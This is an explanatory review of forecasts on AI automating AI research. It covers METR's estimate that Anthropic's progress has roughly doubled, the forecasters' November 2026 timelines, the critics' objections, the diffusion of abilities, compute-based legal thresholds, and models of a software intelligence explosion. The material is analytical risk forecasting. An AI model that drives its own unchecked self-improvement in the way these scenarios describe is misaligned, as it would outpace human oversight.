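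The third anchor is revenue. The leading company's annual revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the forecasters extrapolate this trend to the revenue they would expect a company to have when it had just built an automated coder. Customers' payments are harder to inflate than survey answers. But revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company sets aside for customers, and the revenue expected when the automated coder arrives is another guess.

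All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weak evidence, though, because the same few people chose the parameters for all three. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Lifland had already seen the output of the simpler speed-up model.

The August version also shows by default progress on the Epoch index instead of effective compute. Software efficiency is the compute saved in reaching the same level of ability, so effective compute cannot be defined without choosing a measure of ability. The forecasters added that it was becoming harder to defend treating training compute as a single number that determines ability.

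### METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace

The forecasts changed again in November, mainly because of one measurement. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, and judged that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a factor closer to 1.3 or 3.

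Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR reached that estimate. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, which covers both released and unreleased models. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores give values from 1.1 to 2.9.

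With models from all developers included, the factor drops to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The lower figure agrees with the public index, on which the best score rose 20 points in the year to November 2026, compared with an earlier trend of about 14 points a year. Progress at the frontier as a whole has probably sped up, but less than Anthropic's has.

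AECI is a capability measure, so it can't show whether gains come from better methods or more compute. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably contributed in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

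Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress. These would show how much less compute Anthropic needs for a given level of ability, and whether that saving has also grown faster.

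Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses public information to estimate the software rate. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the published version. On a logarithmic scale, the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of training compute and software. If each used to contribute half, and the total doubles while training compute grows as before, software's contribution must rise from one half to one and a half times the old total, which is three times its old rate. If software used to contribute two-thirds, the factor is 2.5. Cotra gives a range of 2.5 to 3, widened to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain.

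Researchers' work must have sped up by more than the software rate did, because they also need compute for experiments. If work and experiments matter equally, tripling the software rate takes nine times as much work. Cotra settles on a factor of about 10, because new ideas also get harder to find, and notes that Anthropic staff report about 12. Every step of this conversion adds uncertainty. If the calculation starts from METR's 1.4 instead of 2, and software contributes half, the software rate rises only 1.8-fold and the work about 3.2-fold.

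Anthropic's safety policy also uses a factor of 2, setting a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, if AI is plausibly the reason. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it. In August Anthropic said in a public document that the speed-up was not yet twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put it just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. An estimate of 1.9 with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too imprecise to show whether the true value is above or below 2.

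### The November forecasts

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as AI that a company would choose to have on its own over the world's best human researchers working without AI. Before the report, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast among them, and he gave only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to beat top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

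They read METR's figures as a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, which is about 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 is 1.74). The same calculation would give 1.2 and 2.4 for METR's outer values of 1.3 and 3.

Even with Kokotajlo's settings, Lifland and colleagues' model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November. They therefore kept only the simulations that matched the new figure, which gave a median arrival date of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. Simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

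The February date deserves the least weight. Simulations that pass such a filter also have other unusually aggressive settings. If the measurement is too high, or the model left something out, the filter selects the wrong simulations. When the forecasters also required an acceleration of only 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted dates became later. They have not worked out why the model was wrong.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists several other forecasters who also changed their forecasts, including the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. Many of them were reacting to the same report, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond the report itself.

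### What critics dispute

The most serious objection is that Anthropic's speedup in late 2025 may have come from large-scale reasoning training, which OpenAI had benefited from a year earlier, rather than from coding agents. In a comment added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and that Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speedup, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough.

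This explanation fits the public record well. Epoch AI also links the earlier acceleration to reasoning models, and their late arrival at Anthropic would explain why the factor is smaller when METR includes all developers. The explanation would also change the forecast, because a single change of slope does not keep compounding. METR considered causes other than AI and still thinks AI explains most of the present pace, but its reasons are redacted.

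Anthropic's Mythos models scored far above their predecessors, so the data might show a jump followed by progress at the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the released models alone allow this reading but argues that the unreleased ones rule it out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's public graph and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.6 to 1.7 times the old one also fits quite well. That would still be an acceleration, but a smaller one than METR's central figure. dprkay nevertheless suspects that the current rate is about double the old one, and that it was nearer 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026.

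Tadepalli (2026) at first largely endorsed METR's findings but objects to them in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. One objection is that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experiment compute, which is a likely driver of the acceleration. If so, Cotra's tenfold estimate for researchers' work would be too high. Tadepalli also separates the two milestones in the November forecast, because AI that excels at AI research might still lack data from other fields, and METR's evidence has no bearing on how quickly it would overcome this lack.

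These criticisms are consistent with an acceleration at Anthropic, but they weaken the case for predicting that a superhuman researcher will arrive in a particular year. That prediction depends on what caused the acceleration and whether it continues.

### When others can afford the same ability

Forecasts of when an ability will spread have a firmer basis than forecasts of when one will arrive, because the target already exists and the fixed-performance measure gives the answer almost directly. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on training a model, and a smaller group has $10 million. The group needs the cost to fall a hundredfold. If hardware of a given performance gets 30% cheaper each year, as Gundlach and colleagues assumed, the wait depends on how quickly better software reduces the compute needed.

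| Yearly saving from software | Yearly fall in cost, with hardware | Years until $10 million is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.9-fold | 4.4 |
| 3-fold | 4.3-fold | 3.2 |
| 10-fold | 14-fold | 1.7 |
| 20-fold (Scher's forecast) | 29-fold | 1.4 |

The rates at the bottom of the table suit groups that can distil an existing large model, while groups that must train one from scratch should expect waits closer to those at the top.

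Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish two effects of better compute efficiency. The access effect lets more people reach a given level of performance, and the performance effect lets everyone reach a higher level with the compute they have. The access effect is the fixed-performance measure from a newcomer's point of view, and the performance effect corresponds to the fixed-compute measure. Those with the most compute also benefit from the performance effect, so they tend to discover new abilities first and keep their lead while older abilities spread to others.

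The capability scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues gives a rough estimate of that lead. A hundredfold difference in training compute corresponds to about 18 points on the Epoch index, so a follower with equally good methods and a hundredth of the compute would stay about 18 points behind. That is a delay of about 15 months if the frontier rises 14 points a year, or 11 months if it rises 20. Faster progress at the frontier can therefore shorten the delay without narrowing the gap in ability.

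Real gaps differ from this because methods do not spread evenly. Secrecy and innovations that work best at large scale widen the gaps. Distillation narrows them, but it only helps other labs reach a level the leaders have already reached. A lab with little compute can therefore stay close behind the leaders for years while rarely overtaking them.

DeepSeek is the usual example. By Epoch AI's estimates, its V3 model of December 2024 outperformed GPT-4, which was 21 months older, with about a sixth of the training compute. This implies that the compute needed to match GPT-4 fell at least 2.8-fold per year. On the Epoch index, Chinese developers were about four months behind the frontier in August 2026. The AI Futures forecasters thought the true gap was probably larger, because no Chinese model then seemed to match Mythos Preview, which was about four months old.

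Running a model takes much less compute than training one, so the ability to use models can spread faster than the ability to train them. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a single gaming processor costing under $2,500 could run published models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier.

### Legal thresholds measured in compute

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need special oversight. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's law on frontier models applies to those trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Compute is convenient because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test yet.

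As software improves, though, a fixed compute threshold misses more of the models that have a given ability. European negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023. If the compute needed for a fixed level of ability falls 3-fold per year, a developer in December 2026 could match a model that had been exactly at the threshold with 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP. At 10-fold per year, it would take only 10²² FLOP. To keep covering the same ability, a regulator would have to lower the threshold each year by the same factor as the compute needed falls. Published estimates of that factor range from just over 1-fold to 300-fold.

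A regulator who wants to single out the most advanced models would have to raise its compute threshold over time. Developers keep increasing their training compute, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are no longer exceptional. Epoch AI counted over 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025.

Even a rising threshold can miss frontier models. Reasoning training made o1 much more capable than GPT-4o for little extra training compute, and most of the Claude models of 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Models like these fall below California's threshold, although the law still applies to a company that has trained a model above it.

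The European law partly addresses this problem by letting the Commission change the compute threshold and designate models below it on other grounds, such as their abilities or number of users. This makes compute a first filter, which is a better use for it than defining which models are dangerous. But officials then need tests that can recognise dangerous abilities in models too small to attract attention.

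## Forecasts of AI research that speeds itself up

The November forecasts depend on whether AI can keep speeding up the research that improves it. New chips take a long time to produce in quantity, so forecasters ask whether better software could sustain the acceleration on the same hardware, which is called a software intelligence explosion. In simple models, the answer depends on the returns to research, *r*, which is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of the total research done so far. If efficiency doubles every 8 months and total research doubles every 12, *r* is 12/8, or 1.5.

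The efficiency figures usually come from the fixed-performance measure. Some researchers think this makes estimates of *r* too low, because the measure misses new abilities. Others think the estimates are too high, because some past gains in efficiency depended on growing compute.

### Why the threshold is 1

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the threshold with a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In the model, AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. At first the chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can then run two researchers. How quickly the later doublings happen depends on how many papers each one takes.

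| | Papers per doubling | Months per doubling | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress slows | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 | 0.63 |
| Progress is steady | 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 | 1 |
| Progress speeds up | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | 1.7 |

Ideas get harder to find in all three cases. But the number of researchers doubles with each doubling, so progress slows only if the work required more than doubles. In the last row, infinitely many doublings happen within eight months in the model. In reality, *r* would fall as software approached physical limits, and progress would slow down.

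In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. The next table assumes that the first doubling takes 30 days and that *r* stays constant.

| *r* | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 4.4 years |
| 1 | 1 | 300 days |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 188 days |
| 3 | 0.63 | 80 days |
| 4 | 0.59 | 74 days |

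An *r* below 1 still allows a burst of progress. At 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in the first 300 days, which Eth and Davidson compare very roughly to a year of recent AI progress from software and hardware together.

### Estimates from 2025

The estimates start with fields where Epoch AI had compared efficiency gains with growth in the number of researchers. For image recognition, *r* was about 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson also list 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logical puzzles. Their estimate for algorithms in general is cruder. The median class of algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems, while US programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year, which gives an *r* of 4.

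They thought that post-training might raise these figures by up to a factor of two, and that new abilities could plausibly raise them by another factor of two. Their best guess for *r* was therefore about 1 to 4. They lowered it to about 0.5 to 2 for the case where hardware is fixed, which includes the threshold.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, turned this reasoning into a single estimate.

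| Step | Change | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, as measured | – | 1.4 |
| Better software makes models more capable, not only cheaper | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Post-training adds further gains | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| The scale of hardware stops growing | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse by 2030 | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

They put *r* between 0.4 and 3.6, which gives about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate. They also gave a 60% chance that more than three years' worth of AI progress at recent rates would happen within one year, and a 20% chance that more than ten years' worth would.

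That speed comes mainly from a jump at the start, when AI takes over all the research and software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. Little of it comes from *r* itself. Davidson and Houlden account for researchers getting in each other's way as more of them work in parallel, which weakens the feedback. At their median settings, each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the last, and *r* falls to 1 about a sixth of the way to the limits of software.

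### How much to add for new abilities

Without the doubling in the second row of the table, and with every other step unchanged, *r* would be 0.6, which is on the other side of the threshold.

Davidson and Houlden derive the factor by asking how many extra copies of an AI researcher would be as useful as a smarter one. If training becomes twice as efficient, a developer can train a model as good as one that used to take twice the compute. They estimate that the new model's extra intelligence is worth 1.2 to 2 doublings in the number of copies. The lower figure comes from small machine-learning experiments and the higher one from studies of how much people differ in productivity. The new model also takes less compute to run than an equally good model trained the old way, which adds half a doubling. The totals are 1.7 and 2.5, and Davidson and Houlden choose 2.

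Kokotajlo and Lifland had already objected in April 2025 that a factor of two is too little, because old methods may never match some new abilities, as in their Carlsen example. Their own median for *r* is 4, which they work out from a forecast of how long people would need without help from AI:

1. People would need about 10 years of research, at the 2025 pace, to build an AI as good as the median researcher at a leading company.
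2. They would need another 5 years to match the best researcher. Total research would then have grown 1.5-fold, or 0.58 doublings.
3. Replacing median researchers with the best would make progress about five times as fast, or 2.3 doublings. This figure draws on a survey of eight people who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.
4. Dividing 2.3 by 0.58 gives 4.

If the second step took 10 years instead of 5, *r* would be 2.3. Their 80% range for that step is 1 to 25 years, which gives values of *r* from 17 down to 1.3. The figure of 4 is therefore a guess about research time in another form, so it isn't independent evidence that a factor of two is too small.

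Davidson and Houlden's paper, published four months later, comes closest to a reply. They keep the factor of two. They describe the rival forecast as towards the aggressive end of their range, and their model gives a roughly 20% chance of an even faster explosion. The factor for new abilities would have to be nearly 7 to get an *r* of 4 from their table.

The objection is right in principle, since comparisons between people cannot show the value of an ability that no person has, but it gives no way to choose between 2 and 7. The disagreement matters more for whether an explosion happens at all than for how fast it would be. In the simple model, raising *r* from 1.2 to 4 cuts the time for ten doublings from 188 days to 74, while lowering it to 0.7 extends it to more than four years.

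### New methods at the old scale

The opposite correction is based on retraining experiments, which suggest that some methods save more compute in larger training runs. Training runs could not grow much during a software intelligence explosion, so those methods would help less than they did in the past.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, estimates the size of this effect with invented numbers. In the example, a company trains its best 2025 model with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and newer methods. The company uses the old scaling curve to calculate that the 2025 methods would need 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model. The new methods are therefore 3.3 times as efficient (10²⁶/(3 × 10²⁵)), which Davidson rounds to 3.

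With fixed hardware, the company would also have had only 10²⁵ FLOP for the new methods. It should therefore train a smaller model with the 2026 methods and 10²⁵ FLOP, then find how much compute the 2025 methods would need to match it. In the example, the 2025 methods need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the gain is a factor of 2.5.

Both calculations estimate how much more compute the older methods would need to match the new ones. The same numbers also give a rough estimate of how little compute the new methods would need to match the 2025 model. The advantage of the new methods grows by a third when compute triples. If it changes at the same rate below 10²⁵ FLOP, about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could be enough.

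| Performance to match | New methods use | Old methods need | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actual 2026 model | 3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 3.3 |
| A 2026 model trained at the 2025 scale | 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 |
| The 2025 model | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 2.1 |

The middle figure is the right one for forecasting an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware. The usual calculation overstates the gain, and the fixed-performance measure understates it.

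On a logarithmic scale, going from 3.3 to 2.5 lowers the growth of efficiency, and therefore *r*, by 24%, or by 17% using the rounded figure of 3. Davidson considers an effect of this kind small, but it could still matter near the threshold. If research input had tripled over the year, *r* would be 1.1 by the usual calculation and 0.83 at the fixed scale.

The effect is modest partly because the company in the example measures its progress every year, so a method's advantage has little time to grow before the next comparison. From then on, both the old and the new methods include it. The distortion is much larger over longer periods. If the advantage kept growing by a third with each tripling of compute, someone who compared the same two sets of methods after three triplings would find a gain of 5.9 instead of 2.5.

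Davidson guesses that companies measure progress at short intervals. Most public estimates cover much longer periods. For example, the 8-month halving time for language models is based on data from 2012 to 2023. Outsiders who calculate *r* from such figures are likely to make a larger error than the one in Davidson's example.

Davidson and Houlden had made a larger correction in 2025, multiplying by 9/16, a reduction of 44%. They took the ratio from two halving times for image recognition, 16 months from Hernandez and Brown and 9 months from Erdil and Besiroglu. The 95% interval for the second figure runs from 4 to 25 months, which includes the first, so the support for this correction is weak. Davidson and Houlden also noted that Hernandez and Brown held performance fixed, not hardware, and that progress on fixed hardware might be slightly faster. Their correction may therefore be too large.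 A 24% reduction would give a final estimate of about 1.6 instead of 1.2, but the 24% comes from an invented example, so it is no basis for changing their estimate.

Forethought's notes describe scale-dependent algorithms as only weak evidence that past progress is a poor guide to future progress, and as something that could support an argument for or against an explosion. Companies could settle much of this by training small models with their newest methods and publishing the results, as Davidson asks.

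### Who gets the credit for past progress

Davidson lists Ho's review for Epoch AI among the works that treat scale dependence as a reason to doubt an explosion. Ho also discusses the compute researchers need for experiments. If past progress came largely from running more and larger experiments, a growing number of AI researchers sharing the same chips would achieve much less.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, observe that experts disagree wildly about how much a million outstanding AI researchers would accelerate progress. Tadepalli lists their estimates of *r* as 1.89 for language models, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21, and 1.26 for computer vision. Tadepalli also reports how they count experiments as a research input. About two-thirds of research spending goes on compute, which grows 3.7-fold per year, and the rest on staff, whose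 number grows about 2.3-fold. The weighted average on a logarithmic scale is

0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15

Efficiency grows at about 0.92 on the same scale, according to Tadepalli, so each doubling of total research input brings 0.92/1.15, or 0.8, doublings of efficiency. In an explosion, only the labour part of that input would grow. In a model with fixed shares, like Davidson and Houlden's, doubling labour alone raises total input by a third of a doubling. The returns to labour are then 0.33 × 0.8, or about 0.26, far below the threshold.

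In a forum comment, Davidson gives a reason to think that growth in compute contributed less. The most useful experiments may be those close in size to the largest training runs. Those runs have grown about as fast as the supply of compute, so companies can't run more experiments near that size than before. If only such experiments matter, the growth of compute contributed nothing, and *r* is 0.92/0.85, or 1.08. The same data give 0.26 or 1.08, depending on whether small experiments remain useful as the largest models grow. Davidson thinks they may remain at least partly useful, which would put *r* between the two values.

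Eth and Davidson suggest ways around a shortage of compute. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, and OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from training runs that used less than a thousandth of its compute. AI researchers could also plan experiments better, stop them sooner, and concentrate on prompting and other work that takes little compute. However, Davidson concedes in the forum comment that compute would become more of a constraint as labour became abundant, and that if workers could think ten billion times faster, additional thinking would not help at all.

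Direct evidence on whether labour can replace compute is contradictory. Whitfill and Wu, cited by Tadepalli, estimated the elasticity of substitution between the two, which is high when one input can easily replace the other and zero when it cannot. Their estimate was 2.58 when they counted all research compute, and −0.10, effectively zero, when they counted experiments at the scale of the largest models. More historical data of the same kind would probably not settle the question, so Ho and Whitfill's call for experiments is reasonable.

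### Two conditions instead of one

A single value of *r* treats research as a quantity that enough copies of any AI can supply. Tadepalli points out that some number of first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The October 2026 model avoids this by dividing research into tasks and separating two kinds of progress:

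- Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.
- Efficiency is the output that AI produces on those tasks per unit of inference compute.

Efficiency determines how much AI labour a fixed stock of chips can supply. Call this labour *X*, the human labour *L* and the share of tasks that AI can do *α*. Research needs all the tasks, and a parameter *σ* describes how easily more of one can make up for less of another. Tadepalli assumes that *σ* is less than 1, so tasks that only people can do hold back the rest. Research output then has two ceilings:

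output ≤ L + X

output ≤ L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

The first ceiling rises with efficiency and the second with capability. The next table shows some cases with *σ* set to Tadepalli's baseline value of 0.61.

| Tasks AI can do | AI labour, relative to human labour | Research output, relative to people alone |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 5.8 |
| 99% | 1 | 2 |
| 99% | 1,000 | about 960 |

In the first row, AI labour is abundant, but people still have to do half the tasks. In the second row, AI can do nearly all the tasks, but there is only enough of it to double the workforce. Neither kind of progress can replace the other, so self-sustaining acceleration requires returns above 1 for both.

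Tadepalli calculates each return from growth rates on a natural logarithmic scale. Efficiency grows by 0.92 a year (2.5-fold) and the staff of leading laboratories by 0.86 (2.4-fold), so the efficiency returns are 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizons:

1. The time horizon has grown by 1.93 a year since 2023, or 6.9-fold.
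2. Software accounts for 46% of that growth, or 0.89. Only this part would continue with fixed compute.
3. A parameter *k* describes how research hours divide between short and long tasks. With *k* at 1.31, each doubling of the horizon lets AI do 60% of the work that only people could do before. The human share of the work shrinks at a rate of 1.31 × 0.89, or 1.16.
4. Dividing by 1 − 0.61 gives the rate at which the second ceiling rises, which is 2.98.
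5. Dividing by the growth of research staff, 0.86, gives capability returns of about 3.47. Tadepalli's own figure, from unrounded inputs, is 3.45.

Both returns are above 1, but the efficiency returns only just. Tadepalli then drew each input at random from a plausible range, 200,000 times.

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1 | 49% |
| Only capability above 1 | 37% |
| Only efficiency above 1 | 7% |
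| Neither above 1 | 7% |

The 49% depends on ranges that Tadepalli chose to span the published evidence, and the data are too noisy for a precise probability. Tadepalli stresses that the figure is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80% of draws, which is the more robust result.

Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold. Knowing all five other inputs would remove only 24%, and the rest depends on how the inputs combine. The conditions never held together in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but did in 85% of draws in the fastest fifth.

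The two approaches can lead to opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Davidson and Houlden multiply the gain in efficiency by a factor for capability, while Tadepalli takes the lower of two returns. Doubling 1.07 would put *r* safely above the threshold, but in Tadepalli's model faster capability growth cannot make up for an efficiency return that is too low.

### The efficiency rate

Tadepalli's pooled figure of 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to the estimate from prices, 1.17, which is closest to the quantity the model requires. The other half is split equally among three estimates of training efficiency: 0.99 for language models, 0.92 for computer vision, and 0.09 for the part of Gundlach and colleagues' gains that does not depend on scale. Tadepalli also gives several possible figures for the growth of research input. Changing one choice at a time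 produces very different returns.

| Choice | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.07 |
| Only the estimate from prices | 1.36 |
| Only gains that do not depend on scale | 0.10 |
| Experiment compute counted as research input | 0.80 |
| Research and engineering staff across the whole sector (23% growth a year) | 4.4 |

The simulation does not cover this whole spread. Tadepalli sets the width of the range for efficiency progress by averaging the error margins of the four sources, which ignores how much the sources disagree. The resulting 95% range is 0.42 to 2.02. The estimate of 0.09 lies almost six standard deviations below the middle, so the simulation almost never draws a value that low. Anyone who thinks that most past gains depended on growing compute would expect an explosion in far fewer than 49% of cases.

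The data also cover different periods. The figure for staff growth mostly covers the years since late 2022, while the price data begin in April 2024. Tadepalli acknowledges this mismatch, and also that the model omits compute for experiments.

Tadepalli suggests that policymakers who want to prevent an explosion slow efficiency progress instead of capability progress. At the baseline, a reduction of about 6% would bring the efficiency returns down to 1. But the estimates run from 0.10 to 4.4, so a regulator could not tell whether a reduction of that size was unnecessary or far too small.

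### Long tasks and hard tasks

The capability returns look safer, but they depend on the assumption that task lengths have a Pareto tail. Under this assumption, beyond some length, each doubling of task length reduces the share of working hours in longer tasks by the same factor. The parameter *k* describes how quickly that share falls, and it should not depend on where the tail begins.

In Tadepalli's data, the estimate of *k* rises with the minimum task length, from 0.52 for tasks longer than one hour to 0.73 for tasks longer than two and 1.31 for tasks longer than four. The last estimate, which Tadepalli uses as the baseline, comes from only 15 tasks. The longest task in the data took 18.5 hours, because Tadepalli left out METR's tasks with only estimated times. Leaving them out makes long tasks look rarer than they are, so the true *k* may be lower.

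With a *k* of 0.52, the capability returns fall from about 3.5 to 1.4. If the other inputs do not change, the returns stay above 1 as long as *k* is at least 0.38. But if tasks also cannot substitute for one another at all (*σ* = 0), the same *k* of 0.52 gives returns of only 0.54. Tadepalli's simulation includes such combinations, which is why its median for the capability returns is 2.0 rather than 3.45.

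A larger data set would not entirely solve the problem. METR selected its tasks to test AI systems, so their lengths partly reflect what METR chose to include. The calculation is consistent because it uses the same tasks for the horizon and for *k*, but those tasks are not necessarily typical of AI research. Anthropic has sorted its own research into 378 categories, weighted by staff time, and rated how far AI can do each one. These data would be a much better basis, but Anthropic has published only totals.

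Tadepalli also assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. Length is a poor guide to difficulty for some research tasks. Choosing which experiment to run next may take a good scientist ten minutes and still be harder to automate than a week of routine programming.

The condition would fail if AI remained unable to do a few research tasks. If AI could never do the last 5% of research, output could not rise above about 2,200 times what people achieve alone with *σ* at 0.61, or 20 times with *σ* at zero. Progress would eventually slow, and in Tadepalli's terms there would be no explosion. However, output rising toward the 2,200-fold limit would transform the field long before reaching it, so progress would not necessarily stay close to its present pace if the condition failed.

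### Quality as quantity

Within each task, Tadepalli still treats quality as a form of quantity. An AI that does a task brilliantly counts the same as one that does it adequately at a lower cost. The objection about students and Alec Radford therefore still applies, but less strongly, because it now concerns single tasks rather than research as a whole. It is weak for writing routine code but strong for choosing a research direction, where a thousand mediocre suggestions may be less useful than one good one.

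Tadepalli's definition also counts better work on an existing task as efficiency, but the data measure how much less compute a model needs to reach a fixed score. If a new model far exceeds that score, the 0.92 figure leaves out the extra quality. Kokotajlo and Lifland's objection to Davidson therefore also applies to Tadepalli's estimate of efficiency returns, and suggests that the estimate is too low.

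Tadepalli acknowledges that the model leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman judgement about which experiments to run, and this omission may be large. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey, the median answer was that a company whose staff all chose experiments as well as its best researcher would progress about three times as fast as one whose staff were all average at it. Kokotajlo and Lifland speculate that AI could eventually exceed the best people at this by a factor of 1,000 or more.
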